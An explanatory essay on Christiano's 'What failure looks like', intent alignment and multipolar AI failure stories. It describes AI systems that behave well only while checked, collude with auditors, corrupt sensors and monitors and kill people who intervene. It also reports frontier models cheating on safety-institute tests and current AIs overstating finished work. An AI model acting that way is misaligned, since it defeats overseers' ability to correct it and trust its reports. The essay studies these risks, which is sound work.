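# Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" and whether intent-aligned AI is enough

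## What did Christiano claim, and what does "intent alignment" mean?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano posted the essay *What failure looks like* on the web forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019. It describes how humanity could lose control of its future to AI systems. A LessWrong curator predicted in the comments that the essay and its discussion would serve as a reference work for quite a while, and readers were still asking Christiano questions there years later.

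Christiano once led OpenAI's research on alignment, roughly the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit with the same aim, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Between founding the center and joining the board, he was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

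In "What failure looks like", Christiano argues that AI catastrophe will probably not match what he calls the stereotyped image, in which a powerful, malicious system takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He describes failure in two parts. In Part I, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, so society comes to pursue proxies (measurable stand-ins for what people care about, such as reported crime for actual crime) and slowly loses the ability to steer its own course. In Part II, training also produces systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as that helps them gain influence and then stop, perhaps all at once during a crisis from which people cannot recover.

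Christiano offers these as "the most important problems if we fail to solve intent alignment." The "if" condition is easy to miss, and at least one careful reader missed it. Its meaning also depends on the term "intent alignment," which Christiano uses in an unusually narrow sense.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (April 2018) calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The operator is the person or organisation on whose behalf the AI acts. He called this property "alignment" in 2018, but was using the term "intent alignment" by the 2019 essay.

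Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing their honest best. Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, when H actually prefers oranges. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on how we read "what H wants", and Christiano borrows two terms from philosophy to distinguish the readings. On the *de re* reading, the phrase refers to oranges, the thing H actually wants, so A isn't trying to get it. On the *de dicto* reading, A is trying to get whatever H wants, and chose apples only because it believed H wanted them. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading, so A counts as aligned despite choosing the wrong fruit. If A learned on the way to the shop that H prefers oranges, it would buy oranges instead, unlike an assistant that simply wanted apples.

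An aligned AI would also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask H a question. It would weigh how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the interruption would be. It can misjudge this too, and still be aligned even if it stays silent when it should have asked.

The definition concerns only motives, so it leaves out a good deal, most obviously competence. Christiano writes that a more able assistant is a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. A model can also be able to help without being motivated to. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger gives the example of GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Before anyone had trained it to act as though it wanted to help, GPT-3 did not follow instructions, but it could already translate the names of fruit if a user disguised the request as an unfinished list of translations.

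The definition doesn't require the AI to be knowledgeable either. An aligned AI may overlook a harmful side effect because it knows too little about the world, or may notice the effect but not realise that H would mind. It may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, which is the same kind of error as in the apples example but with higher stakes. An aligned AI also tries to work out what is right but, like a person, may fail. Christiano explicitly allows it moral and psychological errors.

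Finally, the definition covers only the relationship between one AI and one operator. If two operators want incompatible things and each has an AI that is trying to help, both AIs meet the definition, regardless of what happens when their plans conflict.

Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise". He thinks it is a mistake to assume that a trained system is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and people do not try to maximise it. He finds "what H wants" even more problematic. He counts clarifying that phrase well enough to guide an AI's behaviour as part of the alignment problem, even though being right about a particular want is not part of it, so the boundary is less clear than the fruit example suggests.

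### What the essay is conditional on

"What failure looks like" (2019) describes what Christiano expects if people fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. He did not think this was the most likely future. In the comments, he said his median outcome was that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Among the failures, his median was a near miss in which people prevent the most overt disasters, such as AI systems killing people, at least for a long while. His claim that certain problems follow if alignment fails also does not show that successful alignment would prevent those problems or others just as bad.

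The essay also assumes that AI capabilities rise slowly enough for AI to be in broad use across the economy. Christiano warned that with a fast enough takeoff (a very rapid rise in AI capability), his expectations would look more like the stereotype, with the same basic problems playing out inside a single AI lab. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, sees "a meaningful risk" that rapidly accelerating capabilities lead to irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Patel reports that he sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He may therefore no longer find the gradual version most likely.

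Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, wrote the highest-rated comment on the essay. He argued that AI could go wrong in so many separate ways that no single story, however broad, was likely to cover most of the risk. He listed five scenarios that the essay omitted or underplayed, and Christiano sorted them in his reply.

Christiano treated two of the five as risk factors that make his own story worse without changing its outline. In the first, AIs could avoid the difficulties humans have in coordinating, since they could merge their goals and become copies of one another. Some countries might forbid AI-run companies to merge, but others, seeking an advantage, would let one AI run the whole economy, and it would eventually turn on humanity. The second is the stereotyped sudden takeover, which Dai still found plausible if a great deal of computing hardware is already in place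 when the last missing piece of the technology arrives. Christiano kept these scenarios in the background because he wanted to show what failure looks like under something close to business as usual, so that readers could separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about aggravating factors such as war or a fast takeoff.

The remaining three he called different problems, "not related to intent alignment per se", though he added that aligned AI might help people deal with them:

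- AI-powered propaganda leaves all humans effectively insane.
- Groups of humans set off to colonise the universe, and each builds, with the help of its AIs, a utopia that is terrible or that wastes what could have been much better.
- AIs fix some version of human values permanently, to make merging easier or to guard against manipulation, and the version they fix is wrong.

Dai did not see the principle behind this classification. The merging of AI-run economies seemed to him to be a separate problem from intent alignment, and mass propaganda seemed to be an extreme case of Part I, which is the reverse of how Christiano classified them. Dai asked what people should do differently depending on a problem's class, and Christiano did not answer in that thread.

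Dai has a point about propaganda. The essay's first example of an easily measured goal is persuading someone, rather than helping them find out what is true, and Christiano thanks Dai there for making the example crisp. The sorting is easier to defend if one asks what the operators wanted, though the same scenario can then fall on either side. If they set out to manipulate the public and their AIs do so, the AIs are aligned and the harm happens anyway. But if they wanted people to be well informed and got AIs that pursued clicks, intent alignment has failed. The merged economy is a clearer case because it ends with an AI turning against the people it works for, which an aligned AI would not be trying to do.

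Dai also admitted that he had misread the opening lines. He had taken "failure" to mean failure to prevent AI risk in general and had missed the condition about intent alignment, partly because a bug on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, had garbled the formatting. He still worried that readers tend to remember a vivid story about a single risk, and that they will come to see that risk as the main danger from AI unless the author strongly emphasizes that it is one of many.

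### The quarrel over the word

Dai and Christiano had already argued about the word "alignment" in the discussion of the 2018 definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had used "AI alignment" for the whole problem of developing very capable AI so that running it produces good outcomes, meaning results that people would in fact endorse. He reasoned that producing good results should be part of what it means to build an advanced AI, just as staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge. Nobody has a separate theory of bridge safety. Dai preferred this usage partly because it came first. He also objected that the narrow definition excluded problems he considered urgent, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs, and that it implied these problems mattered less.

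Christiano had already written in 2018 that a broader definition would be defensible, but that he liked it less because it included many subproblems that were "much less urgent" and likely to need totally different techniques. When Dai questioned him, he withdrew the remark about urgency and agreed that a definition is a bad place to rank research priorities. He still held that the problems are different in kind, that the narrow one needs its own term, and that a definition by outcomes would count almost any useful work on AI as alignment, including work that only makes a system better at predicting the world. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, defended the narrow definition for a different reason. He argued that an AI that is trying to help could certainly make mistakes but seems much less likely to cause human extinction, so separating motive from competence isolates the most urgent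 part of the problem. Dai replied that the distinction between motive and competence does not separate urgent problems from non-urgent ones.

Neither usage has become standard. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) trace the phrase "AI alignment" to work from around 2016 on the risk of AI takeover, some of it by Yudkowsky and Christiano, and distinguish three current meanings. For some researchers, an AI is aligned if it reliably does the task people want done, and by that standard the apple-buyer is misaligned. For others, an AI is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. In the third sense, which they call "social judiciousness", an AI is misaligned if its use creates or worsens undesirable social trends. A recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished, but polarises its audience,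 is misaligned in this third sense.

Google DeepMind also defines misalignment narrowly, but by the developer's intent rather than the operator's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for cases where an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line without knowing that the line needed maintenance, Shah and colleagues call that a mistake. They use "structural risks" for harms that arise among many people, organisations and AIs, and that changing any one system's alignment would not have prevented. They leave these risks outside the paper's scope. An AI that helps a user with a cyberattack is trying to do what the user wants, but they class this as misuse because the developer didn't want it.

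Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues against defining alignment by outcomes. If every bad result counts as evidence of misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that nobody can test. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000. Its makers would reasonably have called it aligned. If Transformers did severe harm decades later, the same AI would count as misaligned under an outcome-based standard. Großmann wants people to fix the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time. He also sees a weakness in the narrow sense, because "intention" can mean an instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result the user would have endorsed. Christiano faces the same difficulty with "what H wants."

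Whether aligned AI is enough depends almost entirely on how alignment is defined. If it means good outcomes, the answer is yes by definition, which is uninformative. Krueger complains that people who equate "solving alignment" with preventing catastrophe assume away the question of whose intentions the AI serves, which might be settled more by competitive pressure than by what people actually care about. In the narrow sense, aligned AI could still lead to catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), for example, argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that AI aligned with human goals would itself create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. Christiano has never presented narrow alignment as the only concern. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that alignment was what he thought about most often, but that one could imagine AI going poorly in other ways.

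## How could society lose control by getting what it measures?

Christiano opens Part I of the 2019 essay with the example of persuading Bob to vote for Alice. A persuader can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search it for actions that lead him to vote for Alice. Both methods work for any goal that people can easily measure over a short period. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is different because no quick result shows whether the help was any good, so the helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Data can still improve the help, but only if the helper knows what to learn from it.

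In ordinary life, too, it is easier to reduce someone's feeling of uncertainty than to increase their knowledge, and easier to raise their wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue the measurable goal in each pair. Machine learning strengthens that tendency because a computer can try far more strategies than a person can, as long as the results can be scored. Human deliberation about the future gets no comparable boost, so Christiano expects it to grow weaker relative to reasoning refined by trial and error, until measurable goals determine society's direction.

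### How the proxies come apart

At first the proxies serve people reasonably well. A company's profit partly reflects whether customers value its products. But Christiano expects that profit will eventually come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. When shareholders try to use their gains to change the world, their advisers will manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Police forces that aim to reduce complaints and make people feel safer will hide their failures and coerce people who might complain. Laws will seem to address real problems by undermining the public's ability to perceive problems. This last failure is probably the worst, because it makes the others harder to notice.

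For a while, people will notice such failures and fix them by choosing a better proxy or banning a manipulative practice. But as the economy grows more complicated, the fixes become too hard for people to work out. They then hand the work to systems that also learn by trial and error, and judge those systems by some measure of how well the fixes are going. The same problem then arises in the systems doing the repairs, perhaps over a longer timescale. Eventually, millions of automated systems, each pursuing its own simple goal, oppose large-scale reform.

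Christiano thinks some states may slow down or refuse to go along, but that they will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Their citizens would also see neighbours who seem to be thriving, and seeming prosperous is one of the things the systems are optimising for.

There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people will sense a problem, and populist movements may demand reform without knowing what to change. Educated opinion will be divided for good reasons, since people will be getting richer for a time and the loss of control will look much like corporate lobbying or self-serving officials. One could reasonably argue that the AI systems' goals are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, adds that those who think the world is fine could cite excellent figures, while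 their critics might have only a vague sense that it could be better.

Part II adds systems that pursue the proxy only as a means to influence. Training tries out huge numbers of policies and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well too, because good scores get it deployed and trusted. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He finds it very plausible that they would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to avoid them. Testing for good behaviour can make matters worse if it rewards the systems that are best at passing tests. Once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many failures at once, influence-seeking systems may have more to gain from a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour. A war or a serious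 cyberattack could then set off the first failures, and others would follow.

### The story of the failing sensors

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) works through a version of Part I in detail. The story is mostly about outer alignment, which is roughly the match between the goal that designers train for and what they actually want. Inner alignment is the match between that training goal and the goal the system ends up pursuing.

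AI systems in the story run factories, design robots, manage investments and help defence departments decide what to buy. People soon find they can't judge a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so they judge by results, checking whether the products sell, their account balances rise and their cities survive in war games.

Some early results turn out to be false. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which looks fine until the client tries to withdraw. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and reports a great quarter that doesn't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the communications out of it so that everything there seems fine.

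Each of these has an obvious remedy. Trainers penalise the adviser when the fraud comes to light, even if that takes months. They score the factory on the corrected accounts and use satellites to check on the city. The systems learn to avoid anything that people will later recognise as fraud. People then audit the auditors and install so many cameras that if someone tampers with one, a hundred others can see it. When drones begin to steal, kidnap and extort, new surveillance and accounting rules make the attacks traceable. No human really understands the rules, but everyone can tell that they are safe.

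The automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and human chief executives get their talking points from AI assistants. For a time people can still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. Watchdog systems become useless because those trained to be sceptical always report a danger that they can't demonstrate in terms people would understand, while the others always report that there is none.

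Finally the monitoring breaks down, and no report shows it. Machines destroy sensors or insert security flaws into them, seize data centres, and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill the humans who try to intervene. More sensors would not have helped, because the AI systems that designed them could only optimise what people could already measure. Real improvements depended on people anticipating new kinds of trouble and telling true warnings from false ones, which they did far too slowly.

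A reader asked why some security AI would not earn an enormous reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that if the plot were comprehensible, people would train systems to explain it to them. The plot must therefore consist of steps that do not look clearly bad to humans even after someone points out every hidden problem. This is a strong assumption, and he acknowledged that it was one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his default view.

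He himself doubted other assumptions in the story. Alignment is harder in it than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also thought it improbable that every system would keep trying to make things look good to people, as they do in the story. Some might acquire an unrelated goal and turn on humans earlier. He doubted that society would be so unified, and thought AI would probably commit fraud on all sides until civilisation collapsed, well before the sensors failed. He also found the pace a bit fast, with about three years between a "kind of weird" world and explosive technological change. The story is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows how people could lose control even if they made a sensible repair at every step.

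Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had just published a similar story about automated companies, asked whether the misalignment lay in the individual machines or in the system as a whole. Christiano answered that every machine was misaligned. Each one searches for a plan whose outcome humans will judge to be good in hindsight, whether or not it gives them what they want. Together, the machines achieve that goal. He denied that this was a story about helpful machines whose interactions keep them from helping.

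As evidence, he pointed to actions that the machines could easily predict their operators would oppose. The financial adviser can predict that its client will be unhappy on discovering the Ponzi scheme. The machines that build the sensor network plant flaws in it that no human wanted. An aligned watchdog would explain to people how the sensors were likely to become corrupted and advise on policies to prevent it. Competition still matters because it helps explain why people deploy machines they know to be flawed, since they have no aligned alternative that is similarly useful. If they had one, this catastrophe would not happen, though a different one still could among aligned machines.

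### Is the mechanism new, and would it win?

In a comment on the 2019 essay, Tobias Baumann, a researcher on risks of future suffering, doubted that AI would make any of this worse. He argued that organisations already chase what is easy to measure and companies seek influence, yet societies usually keep them in check to some degree. He thought the bias towards measurable goals was a limitation of current machine learning that a generally intelligent system should be able to overcome. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this bias, but said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong, given that machine learning largely consists of trying things and doing more of what works. He added that overcoming the bias does, in a real sense, require "solving alignment".

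That reply leaves open how hard the bias is to overcome, which is a significant concession. One obvious approach is to have people rate an AI's work on a goal that is hard to measure. Clarke argued in a later comment that this doesn't obviously help, because the AI may learn to do whatever gets high ratings, which is another proxy. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, was more hopeful that a system trained to be obedient on short tasks would stay obedient on long ones. Christiano considered this a wide-open empirical question and agreed that good generalisation of this kind would be one way to solve alignment. But he worried that good and bad generalisation would both produce behaviour that looks good over long periods, so people could not easily tell which had occurred.

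Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked whether Part I was about the future. He thought that existing algorithms had already made a bad problem much worse, and that civilisation had little ability left to get anything it couldn't measure within a short feedback loop. Christiano did not reply to him there. But Christiano wrote in the essay that machine learning will amplify tendencies institutions already have, so the two may disagree only about how much of this has already happened.

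Present-day cases suggest that people can still check their measures and correct them. Clarke discusses CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime and which influences officers' pay and promotion. Officers under-reported crime to improve the figures. In New York the reported crime rate fell 80 per cent one year, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 per cent. These are rough numbers from a podcast, but on either figure crime fell substantially, and the misreporting came to light. YouTube's recommendation algorithm used to maximise clicks, and the company changed it to learn from human feedback. Part I describes a world in which people can no longer make such corrections.

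Clarke worried that tampering would be harder to catch with machine learning systems than it was with CompStat, because the systems are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah replied that these systems are much easier to interpret than human brains, so replacing individual employees with AI shouldn't make much difference. He thought a single system that replaced a whole institution probably would be more opaque, but he expected the replacement of individual employees to be the relevant case while there was still time to prevent failure.

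Shah also somewhat expected people to solve Part I by default. He thought the 2019 essay assumes that human reasoning stays about as powerful as it is now, whereas people would naturally use capable AI to improve it. In the 2021 story, people do have excellent AI tutors and are better educated than ever, but they learn very slowly compared with the automated world outside. Whether this answers Shah depends mostly on how fast AI advances. Christiano said the story would be significantly less scary if AI advanced much more slowly, because people would have time to solve these problems.

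Ngo criticized Part II. He went back to the 2019 essay looking for examples of influence-seeking systems to quote, found it "all very vague", and lowered his confidence in the scenario. He couldn't tell from the description of systems that "go off the rails" what they would do, whether they would need control of the military, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop humans from dealing with them one at a time. He had earlier argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would police one another. He said that every world leader could in principle launch a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai answered with the example of the Chinese Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without especially strong means of coordinating.

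In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) gave a fuller account of why AI systems might fail together. When AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, one that rebels will lose unless the others join in, as in a human revolt. The same systems could therefore remain obedient for years or turn all at once. A war might trigger a revolt by making it harder for people to notice problems and respond. Some systems would then start to misbehave, which would make human control look weaker to the rest and lead more of them to join.

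In the talk, Christiano also described how correcting small failures could hide larger ones. Suppose an AI disables a server and its trainers give it a low reward. It may learn to stop misbehaving, or to misbehave only when no human will be able to give it a low reward afterwards. Christiano thought it was unclear which of these training would teach. He put the chance of outcomes like these at tens of per cent, and said that if the problem is real, researchers will probably see clear experimental evidence of it in advance. This account answers Ngo's question about cooperation fairly well, but it explains much less about how the systems would take control of an army. Christiano had warned in 2019 that any precise vision of catastrophe would be highly unlikely to come true.

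### What the end looks like, and why it might last

Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, had a different complaint. He thought Christiano's phrasing systematically misled readers into believing that these scenarios involved no robot armies seizing control of the world. He cited an article by Dylan Matthews for the news site Vox, which said that the first scenario envisioned human irrelevance, but not precisely extinction. Matthews had also taken "influence" to mean social influence, such as a start-up needs with investors. Shulman meant control over the means of coercion, which AI systems could use to dispossess humanity even if all humans united against them.

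Christiano agreed that Vox had misread Part II. He said his word "influence" had probably contributed, since he counted control of the military as a central example of it. He conceded "a miscommunication about the end state" and said the essay's phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. However, he did not think robot armies were a short-term concern in Part I, because the failure he had in mind was a near miss without overt killing at first. He wanted readers to focus on the period when they could still act. Even so, he called Part I misleading about timing, because he expected a robot takeover to follow fairly soon, perhaps within about a year. He said the most misleading part was its last sentence, in which humans spread through the stars with their values as one weak force among many.

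Shulman thought even this intermediate period would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation. If they could no longer undo it, they would go on to lose nearly everything. He could imagine one mixed outcome, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remain under human control.

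Clarke's 2020 clarification takes up the question of permanence. If Part I doesn't kill everyone, it is an existential catastrophe only if people can never reverse it, and Clarke thought the essay unclear about why they couldn't. He proposed five mechanisms:

- Companies and governments that give up the proxies lose ground to rivals that keep them.
- People who profit from the systems lobby against regulation.
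- Rising indicators leave real doubt about whether anything is wrong.
- Society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them.
- The systems themselves resist correction.

Clarke thought the colonisation of New Zealand was a fairly close analogy. Māori tribes that traded land for British guns gained an advantage, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade made the Māori better off at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi. But the sales also gave the British land where they could settle more people and build up their power, and once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. Shah liked the comparison, but thought that dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect a permanent loss. Clarke thought such precedents were far from decisive. In a footnote, he also worried that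 Part I could happen even if people had solved intent alignment, but he left that possibility for another time.

Another commenter objected that most of these mechanisms only delay a fix. People may find it very hard to give up AI, but they can improve it while still using it, unless the AI resists. Christiano later took a similar position, treating the catastrophic versions of Part I as a form of misaligned power-seeking, which he called "the main way the problem is locked in". Poor measures might also make AI less useful for tasks such as improving government, but he saw that as a missed opportunity, not an existential risk in itself.

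The two parts of the essay are more alike than their titles suggest. Clarke later wrote that many readers, including himself and Ngo, had misread Part I as being about narrow AI systems without goals of their own. The systems in both parts are equally capable of pursuing goals, and they end up controlling humanity's future. The difference is that training teaches them to produce high scores in Part I and to seek influence in Part II.

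### Models that cheat on tests

Current AI systems sometimes reach a measured goal by means that people have forbidden. In results from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of its task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five frontier models cheated in the institute's cybersecurity tests, though nobody had specifically prompted them to, and when asked about it afterwards they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The reported rates are lower bounds, because the automated monitor that read each model's full reasoning and actions may have missed some cases. The models were not simply confused about the rules. For example, The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports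 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway. These findings support the premise that a capable system may pursue the score at the expense of what its examiners intended. But the examiners had written rules and a complete record to check, whereas Part I concerns goals that nobody knows how to write rules for, in a world too complicated for people to follow the record. Testing one model at a time also cannot show whether courts, regulators and competing companies would correct such behaviour faster than it spread through society.

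## Would competition ruin a world where each AI is aligned to its own user?

Competition is more to blame in Andrew Critch's story about automated companies than in the story of the failing sensors. Christiano wrote in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* that Critch's story had reminded him to publish his own. In the comments on Critch's post, the two men argued at length about whether such a catastrophe could happen if each AI were aligned to its own operator.

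### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, though no single person, company or machine is the cause. "Multipolar" means that many actors have powerful AI. The main story begins when software companies start selling "management assistants" that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, including some of the conflict resolution. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Eventually a group of them in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, called the production web, can run without anything from outside.

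People benefit for a while. Workers retire on generous terms and goods are very cheap, so harm is hard to prove under competition law that looks at consumer welfare. The companies deal in digital currencies that leave regulators no paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone is sure the companies aren't serving humanity, people depend on them too heavily to stop them. The farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need gradually run out.

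Critch then varies the story. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose significance. All three versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it.

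In the production web, competitive pressure keeps firms automating, because a firm that declines loses its business to a faster one. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says that roles and market structure, such as monopolies, unions and regulatory capture, account for the outcome better than the choices of particular firms. Critch therefore doubts that aligning individual AIs would be enough. He also wants people to reduce competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. In the comments, he put the chance of human extinction this century through such a race between two or more cultures at 10 per cent or more, compared with about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single power.

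Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that the machines in these stories are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they don't serve their owners' goals. Critch's wording partly supports her. He writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which developers tuned for productive business practices, and that people finally realise these objectives are misaligned with human survival. To show that competition could ruin a world of aligned AI, he needed a case where each machine does what its operator wants.

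### A board that stops checking

He offered one when Christiano asked what an aligned chief executive would decide as its company stopped benefiting people. Suppose a board puts an AI in charge of its company. At first the AI meets the board regularly, and the board's comments keep its decisions close to what the board wants. But the meetings are slow, and rivals that have dropped them move faster, so the board tells the AI to act without meetings. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop.

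This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by dropping the meetings, whatever its rivals do, but they would all prefer that every company keep the meetings. An agreement would solve the problem, but neither the boards nor their AIs manage to reach one. Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle. He calls the AI "highly aligned" because it is following the board's instruction to go faster.

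Christiano thought an AI was plainly misaligned if it kept its board content from day to day while drifting ever further from what the board wanted. He considered this a standard example of what alignment research exists to prevent. He compared the AI to someone who takes your belongings and will return them only if you check every day. If the AI understands that its actions will lead to the board members' deaths, and behaves well only when they can check, it isn't trying to do what they want.

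Fewer meetings could do harm in two ways. The AI may guess wrongly about what the board would have said, like the assistant who bought apples for someone who wanted oranges. Such an AI is still aligned, though its mistakes could be very serious. Or it may know that the board would object and carry on anyway. Only this second failure fits Christiano's description, and Critch's ending seems to need it, because a chief executive would know without a meeting that its directors want to stay alive. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on how much work a check-in takes. If one team can correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned. If correcting it takes a large part of the human effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better.

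Christiano also argued that an aligned firm would automate, join the production web and produce about as efficiently as any other. Competition explains why the firm produces so much, but not why it would stop passing the proceeds to its shareholders, who could spend them on food and clean air. If oxygen were running short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure it as they now do to secure electricity for factories.

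One commenter doubted that companies have this goal even today. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by destroying a competitor that the same people own. An AI that maximised the share price would be aligned with the company's stated aim and still harm its owners. The gap between the share price and the owners' interests is real, but it comes from what the operator asks for. An AI trying to help the shareholders themselves would notice it.

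Critch expected companies to work hard on alignment whatever researchers did, because they want products that do as they are told. He preferred new researchers to study bargaining and cooperation. Christiano replied that customers will often be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appear to do good work and pass audits, so commercial pressure may not make AI safe. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a mild version of this in current systems, which oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. These faults appear mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard for a program to check, where an inattentive board would miss them.

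### Do small errors multiply?

Critch thought Christiano was treating alignment as all or nothing, and preferred to treat it as a matter of degree. He warned against rounding a number very close to 1 up to 1, because 1 to the millionth power is still 1, while 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 in 10^44.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to some kinds of error. It holds if an AI's work passes through a million successors and each keeps 99.99 per cent of the previous one's alignment. It also holds if each of a million decisions carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an irreversible disaster, so that the chance of avoiding them all is about 4 in 10^44. But if an AI makes a million separate decisions and each loses 0.01 per cent of its own value, the total loss is still 0.01 per cent.

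The result also depends on how often drift is corrected. If each decision adds 0.01 percentage points of drift, and a check after every decision removes half of the accumulated drift, the amount left after each check never exceeds 0.01 points. If the board checks only once every thousand decisions, the amount left after each check approaches 10 points. Without any checks, drift keeps growing. This is a better argument for Critch than his own, because competition in his story removes the checks that would stop small errors from accumulating.

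Checks also have to find the error. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* describes a hypothetical case in which developers use lie detectors to correct an AI that keeps drifting as its memories grow longer. Each correction works a little less well than the last. Because the developers correct only the agents whose misalignment they can detect, undetectable misalignment survives and becomes more common. The scenario isn't based on a measured rate of drift, but it gives a reason why repeated correction might fail.

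An aligned AI might also help to correct itself, since it would try to find out when it had misunderstood. Critch considered whether well-aligned systems would converge on perfect alignment this way, but doubted that many would start close enough. Christiano was willing to speak of degrees of alignment, but argued that the machines in the production web know of actions that would be much better for their owners and don't care. He did not consider this a small gap in alignment.

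Small gaps between an AI's values and human values can matter even if they never grow. A commenter imagined two AIs that each give 90 per cent weight to human values and 10 per cent to controlling resources. If they have learned to play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the only equilibrium available might be a ruthless contest that makes the Earth uninhabitable. The commenter doubted this was likely, because an AI that chose whatever plan people would approve of would reject the contest, and AIs that bargained so badly would probably also be bad at gaining resources.

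### What it costs to keep human values

Christiano's main reply was that people who spend some of their wealth on living well would lose ground to rivals who reinvest everything, but only very slowly. In his example, everyone else saves 99 per cent of their income and you save 95 per cent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, your share of it has fallen by about half.

His figure is somewhat too pessimistic if wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. The economy has grown by a factor of 10,000, so your wealth has grown by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900. Dividing one by the other gives the fraction of your original share that you keep:

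10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

You lose a bit less than a third. The result is much worse for people who save less, as the same formula shows:

| You save | You keep this much of your original share | Your own wealth grows |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 69% | about 6,900-fold |
| 50% | about 1% | about 105-fold |
| 25% | about 0.1% | about 10-fold |

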